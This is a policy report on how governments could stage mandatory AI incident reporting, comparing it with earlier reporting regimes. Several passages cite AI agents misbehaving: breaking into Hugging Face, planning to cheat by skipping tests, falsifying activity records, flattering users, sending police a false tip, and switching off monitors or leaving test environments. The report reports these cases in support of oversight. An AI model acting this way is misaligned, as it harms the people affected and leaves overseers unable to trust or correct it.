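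An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then be enforcing the duty to control dangerous models more than the duty to report on them, and would still have to overcome the exclusion for testing before release. The Hugging Face break-in took place three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone under Article 55, so any penalty may cover only failures that continued into August.

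## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases differ at least as much in the number and quality of reports as in the order of the duties. The European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, while the FDA receives more device reports than its staff can read.

| Case | Who receives reports | Duty to fix when reporting began | Phasing | Main problem | Later change |
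|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | FDA; hospitals also tell manufacturers | Weak; no power to order recalls until 1990 | Fixed dates, manufacturers before hospitals | Too many from manufacturers, too few from hospitals | Summaries; a sample of hospitals |
| European drugs | National regulators, then a central database | Yes | Readiness trigger for central reporting | Duplicates | Companies' signal notices dropped |
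| Data breaches | Affected people, regulators or both | Yes under the GDPR; California's first law required only notice | Fixed dates | Too many minor reports | EU proposal for a higher threshold |
| Software vulnerabilities (EU) | National teams and ENISA; firms also warn users | No, it follows 15 months later | Fixed dates, high threshold | Too early to tell | None yet |
| Suspicious activity | Financial intelligence units | Does not apply, since banks report on customers | More types of business added over time | Too many | Guidance against needless filing; higher British limit |
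| Financial controls (US) | Investors and the public | Yes, since 1977 | Tiering by company size | Cost for small firms; repeated weaknesses | Small companies exempt from audits |
| AI in California | Cal OES | Only each developer's own safety plan | Fixed date, very high threshold | Too few | None yet |
| AI in the EU | AI Office and national authorities | Yes, but no fines in the first year | Fixed dates | Too few, and incomplete | High-risk rules postponed |

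### Did the order matter?

A legal duty to fix problems did not ensure that they were fixed, even where that duty came first. Many small American companies, for example, still disclose the same weak accounting controls year after year. The argument for building capacity first is therefore more about staff, skills and systems than about when a legal duty begins.

The FDA's record supports that argument because its difficulties lasted so long. Device reports doubled between 2003 and 2007, to about 150,000 a year. A federal inspector general found that analysts read fewer than a third of them within 30 days and fewer than half within 60, according to HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009). FDA officials told GAO in 2008, 24 years after mandatory reporting began, that they still could not review every report. The FDA also lacks capacity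 at the last stage of the process. It oversees about 900 device recalls a year, and the trade magazine 24x7 reports that FDA staff often have no time to read manufacturers' progress reports or check corrections in person.

There is little sign that waiting longer to require reports would have helped the FDA. In the eight years between gaining broad authority over medical devices and requiring reports, it did not build a system for spotting trends. European drug regulators used their waiting period better, but they kept receiving ordinary reports throughout.

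The best example of early reporting leading to more capacity is the FDA's power to order recalls. After examining device reporting and recalls, GAO told Congress in 1989 that existing law limited the FDA's ability to start corrective action itself. The next year, Congress gave the agency the power to order recalls. The FDA has used it only four times, according to the think tank CEPR, because manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves. Some may do so because they know the FDA could order one. Reports were much less successful at winning money for staff, as the Office for Civil Rights found.

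Mandatory reporting may also have prompted repairs. The reporting rule took effect in 1984, and GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989) counted no more than 200 recalls a year before 1985 and about 300 or more a year afterwards. However, GAO found the required report in only 22 percent of the recall files. Manufacturers may have examined complaints more carefully because of the rule and then recalled products without filing the report. Something else could also have caused the increase, and there was no similar industry without the rule to compare it with.

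Only a few of the studies in these cases had a comparison group, including those on breach laws, the $75 million line, software patches and inspections of Italian banks (by Gara and colleagues). They estimate the effect of a duty, an inspection or publication. None compares a regulator that built capacity first with a similar one that required reports first, so the evidence on which should come first is from case histories.

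### Four reasons for the differences

Regulators had the least work to do when someone else could act on the reports. People can freeze their credit after a data breach, and lenders can charge more when a company discloses weak controls. Surgeons could do nothing with the stapler reports because the FDA kept them out of its public database. Even public reports can be hard to interpret. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) points out that, for most devices, there are no reliable figures on how many are in use. A surgeon who finds 50 reports about one stapler and ten about another cannot tell whether the first fails more often or sells better.

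Penalties help explain why some regulators get too many reports and others too few. Regulators fine banks mainly for cases the banks miss, so banks report too much. Device manufacturers report on themselves, and enforcement was weak for years. GAO found in 1989 that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. One company received at least 70 complaints linking its home apnea monitor to patients' deaths between 1983 and 1989. The FDA inspected the company repeatedly but took four years to identify its under-reporting, according to GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor*.

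Heavier fines might have brought in the missing reports, but those reports would have added to the FDA's backlog. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some American aviation reporting systems instead offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report. Immunity makes sense when people are afraid to report their own mistakes. It would do much less for banks, which already report too often.

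Volume matters less when staff can group reports about the same problem. The European Medicines Agency received more than 1.2 million drug reaction reports in 2016 and reviewed just over 2,000 potential signals, or about one for every 600 reports, according to Pink Sheet's *New EudraVigilance System To Usher In Simplified Reporting of ADRs*. The FDA could also have grouped many reports in the 1980s, when GAO found that ten devices accounted for about 63 percent of reported problems, but FDA analysts lacked the data-processing skills to take full advantage of this. Reports of suspicious payments are harder to group, because two customers who behave oddly may have nothing else in common.

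Finally, some reports are dangerous to collect. A list of unpatched software flaws would help an attacker, and a leaked bank report could warn a criminal or embarrass an innocent customer. Reports of faulty infusion pumps or drug side effects mainly put patient privacy at risk, which regulators can protect by removing names. The more dangerous a report is, the fewer people can safely see it, so the regulator has to do more of the work itself.

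### What each relief measure hides

Severity triage keeps every report but delays those that look minor. At the FDA, the delayed reports included malfunction reports that could have warned of later injuries. The delay does less harm if staff enter every report into a searchable database immediately and postpone only the full review.

Summaries hide the details of each event and can also hide the number of events. Some makers of pelvic mesh filed a single public injury report with a spreadsheet attached. Kaiser Health News found that one such report could cover as many as 1,175 patients. The FDA now requires a separate malfunction summary for each combination of brand, model and problem, according to its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* page. This limits what a manufacturer can combine, but a new fault can still go unnoticed if the manufacturer gives it an old code.

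Changing the rules on summaries also distorts trends. Medtronic publicly reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption. Someone who did not know about the exemption might have thought the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

A higher threshold leaves many events unreported. FDA Law Blog's *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (2010) proposed abolishing malfunction reports, arguing that they could not be essential because FDA analysts had read so few of them. This argument is partly circular, since an unread report cannot prove useful. But the queue example gives it some support, because the extra reports slightly reduced the number of grave cases the office reviewed. However, a higher threshold also keeps the office from learning of some grave cases it could have reviewed with a few more staff.

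Sampling misses failures outside the chosen sites and is likely to miss rare ones. Unlike the other measures, though, it could let the FDA calculate failure rates, because a small group of hospitals could record how often they use each device as well as how often it fails.

Triage and summaries are easier to reverse than the other two measures. A regulator can return to a delayed report or ask a manufacturer for the details behind a total, but it cannot recover the details of an incident that nobody had to report unless the law requires firms to keep their own records, as the GDPR does for data breaches.

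### Where AI fits

Each earlier case resembles AI in some respects, but none is a close match.

| Earlier case | Similarity to AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | The same fault can appear in many places before it hurts anyone | Only a few developers make the most powerful models, while thousands of firms make devices |
| European drugs | Some harms appear only after many people use the product | A drug usually stays the same for years, so analysts can compare reports over time |
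| Data breaches | Affected people may need a quick warning | They may not know that AI was involved, or have any way to protect themselves |
| Software vulnerabilities | One flaw can affect many users, and describing it can help attackers | A developer may have no patch that reliably removes a model's unwanted behaviour |
| Suspicious activity | Someone has to judge ambiguous signs | Developers report on themselves, so they have more reason to keep quiet |
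| Financial controls | A few large firms account for most of the activity and can pay auditors | AI auditors have no settled standard to apply |

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, describes aviation as the most informative model for incident reporting. It draws on a proposal to improve the EU AI Act by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. Both ideas suit AI because a few developers hold most of the evidence about their own failures.

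The most powerful models are unlikely to produce a backlog like the FDA's soon because so few developers make them, but each incident could take experts weeks to investigate. The EU's rules on high-risk systems could eventually produce many more reports, because far more companies sell hiring or grading tools than train frontier models.

Developers may also miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Evidence may also be spread among the developer, a cloud provider and the company whose product uses the model, whereas a hospital has the patient and the device in the same building.

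Even counting incidents is difficult, because one model can serve many products. Suppose a model gives the same dangerous medical advice through 200 apps. Counting this as one incident hides how far the problem has spread, while counting it as 200 makes one fault look like many separate failures. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes explicit rules for what one record represents, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explores how software could link new reports to known incidents. Staff would still have to decide whether the fault lay in the model or in the way the apps used it.

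Existing reporting systems may also be poor at detecting software failures. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of 5.1 million FDA device reports from 2015 to 2019 were about products that were purely software. The figure excludes software built into other devices, and few purely software products may have been in use. But some users may also not have recognised a program's wrong answer as a device failure.

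AI products also change faster than drugs or pacemakers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that audits before release are difficult because the products keep changing, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in a clinical trial. A developer may also replace a model before a regulator has enough incident reports to see a pattern. Incident categories go out of date too. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a technical classification that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Old reports can still be useful when a developer builds a new model in much the same way, since it may have the same faults.

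## How serious-incident reporting for AI could be phased in

Most governments can still choose the order in which they introduce duties, because few require AI incident reports. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Ten of the 20 have no rule of their own requiring serious AI incidents to be reported, although EU law applies in two of those, France and Germany.

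They count a reporting duty as complete if it names a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions they found that require or recommend a report, 19 state no consequence, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three are in the EU AI Act: Article 73 and a new provision that applies Article 73's deadlines to reports sent to the AI Office. The third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Since Article 73 probably has no practical effect before December 2027, the Brazilian rule may be the only one of the three in operation today.

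None of the 20 has a binding duty to report near misses. A separate survey of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What existing proposals say about order

Researchers have written much more about what firms should report than about when each duty should begin or who should read the reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent, and plan repairs, with follow-up to confirm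 them. Governments would pilot safe harbours for firms that report early and candidly, and lessons from incidents would be shared across the industry. The brief's summary does not order these measures or discuss how many staff a regulator would need.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed standard contents for mandatory reports, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. It also recommended an independent agency to uncover facts that aren't apparent when a firm files. Its executive summary does not say whether the agency should exist before reporting starts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out seven dimensions of a reporting system, such as who receives the reports and what happens afterwards, but staffing and timing are not among them.

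*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises governments to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria elsewhere have risked "drowning signal in noise", and widening the criteria as governments learn from the reports. It also suggests letting the responsible agency widen them itself. In SB 53, California followed the advice to start with a narrow definition of a critical safety incident, but left any change to that definition to the legislature.

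The report also warns that investigation can be expensive. It cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyberattack reports would cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though the expected benefits are far larger.

Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty gives the authority more work, particularly if staff must read each report, and that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk. They leave open how wide the duty should be. Matias and Zhang complain that standards are missing, which implies that standards should come early. They also want to make reporting cheaper, which would help small firms but could increase the number of reports. In their summary of the memo, they do not discuss who would read the reports.

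Two proposals from 2024 address governments' capacity to handle incident reports. Shaffer Shane recommended that the UK's technology department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. This work would start with the most urgent gap and could eventually include collecting reports from all UK regulators. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists government resourcing among the conditions for useful reports. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

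### Everything at once

Supporters of starting every duty at once can point to how fast AI develops. Under a three-year schedule, developers could release several generations of models before the last duty began. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after the first warning signs, so a near-miss duty that starts in 2028 would not help with a similar case next year.

The duties also depend on one another. An office cannot easily check a report unless the developer has kept its logs, and it can do little with the report if it has no power to act.

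Phasing in rules also carries a political risk, because legislators often act once, after a scandal, and may never return to what they left for later. The delayed audits for California's AI developers and for small American companies never began. The FRONTIER Act, a bill put before Congress in July 2026, combined transparency rules, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power, and would have overridden some state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how AI oversight went from a fringe issue or bargaining chip to a subject of serious debate within a week.

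The political argument is the most persuasive of these, but it supports passing the duties together more than starting them together. One law can contain every duty and give each its own start date. Starting them all on the same day would require agreed definitions, trained auditors and experienced investigators, all of which are still scarce.

### Capacity first

An incident-reporting office has good reasons to hire staff, write its form and secure its database before asking for reports. Staff will search the first year's records for a long time afterwards, so a poor form does lasting damage. Developers who send detailed reports and hear nothing back may put less effort into the next ones. It would also be dangerous for an office with weak security to hold descriptions of unrepaired faults in widely used agents.

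However, the survey of 20 jurisdictions gives a reason for doubt, because governments can spend years preparing for a reporting duty that they never introduce. Canada has a body that evaluates AI and the United Arab Emirates has a financial supervisor that could receive reports, but neither country requires anyone to send them reports. Six of the 27 reporting provisions depend on a database, a channel or rules that governments have yet to create. Of the 31 bodies set up specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill.

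An office that receives no reports also has trouble preparing to handle them. It can practise on invented cases, but it cannot know which faults are common or how long they take to assess, and it cannot easily show a finance ministry why it needs more people.

### A staged start

Under a staged start, the requirement to report the gravest incidents takes effect almost immediately, while reports are still few enough for the office to give each one proper attention. The office uses these reports to estimate how much capacity it will need for the next group. If the form turns out to be confusing, only a handful of developers have to change their systems instead of hundreds.

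A phased process risks stopping after the first stage. SB 53 could be seen as a sensible first stage with no second. Each step therefore needs a deadline as well as a readiness condition. The law for Europe's drug database did not set such a deadline.

### How much work near misses would create

Near misses are the hardest reports to schedule because there could be so many of them. Suppose six developers each file ten a month and staff spend 40 hours on each report. The 60 reports would take 2,400 hours. The AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people in August 2026. If each person has 130 hours a month for casework, a unit of that size has 4,680 hours, and the reports would take about half of those hours.

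Ten a month is a plausible guess. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. At that rate, a developer would reach ten in five or six runs.

| Assumptions | Reports a month | Staff-hours | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 2,400 | 51% |
| 20 near misses per developer | 120 | 4,800 | 103% |
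| 20 developers instead of six | 200 | 8,000 | 171% |
| 10 hours per report | 60 | 600 | 13% |
| One hour to sort each report, 40 more for one in ten | 60 | 300 | 6% |
| Only a third of staff time free for near misses | 60 | 2,400 | 154% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because the same people must also evaluate models, check documents and handle serious incidents. An investigation that occupies four people full time for three months takes 1,560 hours.

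The load could also grow quickly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. If near misses grew at the same rate, 55 percent a year, the 60 reports a month would increase enough to take up all of the unit's time in about 18 months. Greater use of AI and more news coverage may explain part of the rise, but an office has to read the extra reports whatever the cause.

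### Six steps with dates and tests

The dates and percentages below are examples. A legislature could adjust them to the size of its regulator and the number of developers it covers.

| Step | Trigger | Latest start after the law passes | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log retention and a contact point | The law passes | 3 months | In a drill, every covered developer produces the requested logs within two days |
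| 2. Grave incidents from the largest developers | The contact point answers test calls day and night | 6 months | For three months, staff assess every real or practice report within one working day |
| 3. A response deadline for the regulator | The office passes the test in step 2 | 12 months | For six months, the office meets 95% of its deadlines, and all of them for the gravest cases |
| 4. Near misses in summary form | A common form and a searchable database are ready | 18 months | In a sample, nine in ten entries match the developer's logs |
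| 5. Independent investigation | A first team has been hired and has legal powers | 24 months | The team publishes one full investigation and checks the repair |
| 6. Wider coverage | Incident reports take less than half of staff time | 36 months | A yearly review decides whether to widen or narrow the duty |

If the office has not met a condition by the latest date, the next step should begin anyway, in a reduced form if necessary. For example, near-miss summaries could start with only two or three kinds of event. The government would also have to publish what was missing and what it would cost to provide. This would make delay embarrassing without sending the office reports it cannot handle.

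**Log retention and a contact point.** Developers should keep logs from the start because nobody can recreate them later. The regulator needs very few staff for this step. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators need records of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The records can include the agent's written reasoning, which in one evaluation revealed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code.

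Developers should also record changes in training. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, might have caused this in combination.

Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent police a false tip, so a 30-day retention period for logs would be too short. Six months would allow for slow detection. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their activity records, which is a reason to keep a copy that agents cannot alter. But keeping logs longer means storing more private conversations, so the law could require long retention only for agents that can act on other computers and exempt ordinary chats.

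New York has already begun setting up the contact point. On November 10, 2026, it opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

The largest developers would be the first to report grave incidents, much as Sarbanes-Oxley started with larger companies. The definition of a grave incident should cover break-ins by an AI agent into someone else's computers, even if nobody is hurt. Otherwise a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might again fall below the threshold. Developers would send a short notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident and provide the details later.

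Criminal law is unlikely to reveal such cases. Fischer and Presta explain that the US computer fraud law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

The office may receive no real reports for months, so it should practise with invented ones. It should also check complaints and news coverage for incidents that developers have not reported.

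The regulator will learn from early reports how long its decisions take. It can then commit to a deadline before near-miss reports add to its work. The deadline could be seven days from the detailed report, not from the first notice. Within that time, the regulator would have to close the case, request more information, investigate or order a measure, and write down its reason. Overdue cases would go automatically to a senior official outside the unit handling them, and the regulator would publish how many there were.

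**Near misses.** Each developer would file a monthly summary with the number of near misses of each kind, a short account of the most serious ones and a measure of use, such as the hours its agents ran, so that the office could calculate rates. Abraham, Chen and colleagues were able to divide self-driving car incidents by miles driven in California in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Most kinds of AI have no equivalent measure of use.

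If staff spend 20 hours on each of six summaries and 40 hours on each of five cases they select from those summaries, they will spend 320 hours a month, or 7 percent of the unit's time. Developers would keep the full record of every event in case the office asks for it.

The law should list the events that count, such as an agent leaving its test environment or switching off a monitor. Schwab and colleagues write that under the EU's code of practice, a near miss counts only if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe it seriously undermines the model's safety case. That leaves the decision to the company with the most reason to avoid reporting. South Korea's voluntary guidance has a simpler test, under which financial companies should report when a serious incident "may occur".

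Near misses are also the best place to try a safe harbour, because nobody has suffered harm that a court would need to compensate. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. For AI, the protection could cover events that developers report promptly, and developers would lose it if they hid or altered evidence.

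**Independent investigation.** GovAI and CSET want investigators who do not depend on the developer. The office should be able to hire outside experts from the second step, but recruiting a permanent team will take longer. The team would need powers that METR lacked at OpenAI: to choose the period it examines, question managers, demand records and publish without the company's approval. It should also return some months later to check whether the repair works. If no grave incident has occurred, the team can investigate a near miss, which would be good practice and might prevent something worse.

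**Wider coverage.** The last step would bring in smaller developers, companies that use agents, and cloud providers. Matias and Zhang would judge an AI agent's risk by its autonomy, its tools and where it is used, arguing that the computing power used in training is a poor test. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. That is a reason to cover the riskiest agents well before the three-year limit, whoever makes them.

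The California report recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Users may notice harms that developers cannot see, but they could send far more reports than six companies would. The office should be able to narrow the duty again if the additional reports prove uninformative.

### Confidentiality and public warnings

New York and California both exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal reporting hub, probably run by NIST, where only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. Confidentiality makes firms more willing to explain what went wrong, and it keeps attackers from learning about faults before developers fix them.

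But the people affected may need to act quickly, and can do so without the technical details. A developer could tell a victim which systems its agent had entered and when, without explaining how the agent got past its controls. The duty to tell victims should therefore be separate from the duty to tell the regulator and start with the second step.

The public could receive a short notice within 30 days that names the developer and the kind of failure. The office could postpone the notice if it gives a reason, but the postponement should expire unless the office renews it. The California report suggests sharing anonymised findings with other companies, though anonymity would be hard to maintain with only six developers.

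### When a regulator knew and did not act

Suppose an office receives a report in March that a popular AI agent can disable a hospital's security software, and does nothing. In May the same fault delays treatment and a patient dies. The family can reasonably ask why the office did not act on the report.

If the office had to pay damages for every such case, it might order companies to shut down systems over minor faults, much as banks report innocent customers to avoid fines. The government would also have a reason to keep the reporting threshold high, since nobody could blame the office for failing to act on a report it never received. Full immunity would create the opposite problem, because the office could ignore a report without having to pay damages.

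A compromise would let a court order the office to make an overdue decision without telling it what to decide. Damages would be available only if the office had ignored a grave report altogether. A written reason, which the NHTSA panel in the GM case never gave, would protect staff who made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. The developer should remain responsible throughout, and should not be able to argue in its defence that it had told the regulator and was waiting for an answer.

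### One incident, several regulators

If an American company's AI agent copied patient records from a German hospital, the AI Office, a data protection authority, a cybersecurity team and one or more American states might all have an interest. Each could ask for a different form and assume that another was in charge.

The first authority to receive the report could give the incident a shared number and help choose a lead regulator within a day. Reporting to the lead would count as reporting to the other regulators, but they would keep their powers. The California report recommends sharing reports with agencies that have relevant expertise, and warns that separate processes can cause reporting fatigue. A shared number would also prevent one break-in from being counted as five in the statistics.

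Somebody also has to look for patterns across developers. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different providers in the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Some financial rules already require firms to group their own incidents by common cause. A lead regulator could do the same across the AI industry every three months.

### AI-assisted triage

Software could greatly reduce the workload by finding duplicates, translating reports and retrieving similar cases. The evidence for letting it make decisions is weaker. Abraham and colleagues tried to identify trends in AI incidents with statistical models that adjusted for late reports, greater use and media attention. They judged the models inadequate on their own and recommended that expert panels use the results as one source of information. They studied trends, largely using news reports, so their work is only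 indirect evidence about sorting individual reports from developers.

An office could test the software it uses to rank reports by checking some of those ranked low. Suppose it receives 240 reports in a month. Staff review the 20 that the software ranks most urgent, plus 12 chosen at random from the other 220. If one of the 12 is grave, there may be about 18 grave reports among the 220. A sample of 12 gives only a rough estimate, but several months of samples would show whether the software was missing grave cases.

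Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. An office should therefore avoid using a developer's model to rank reports about that developer's systems, and a person should make the final decision to close a case.
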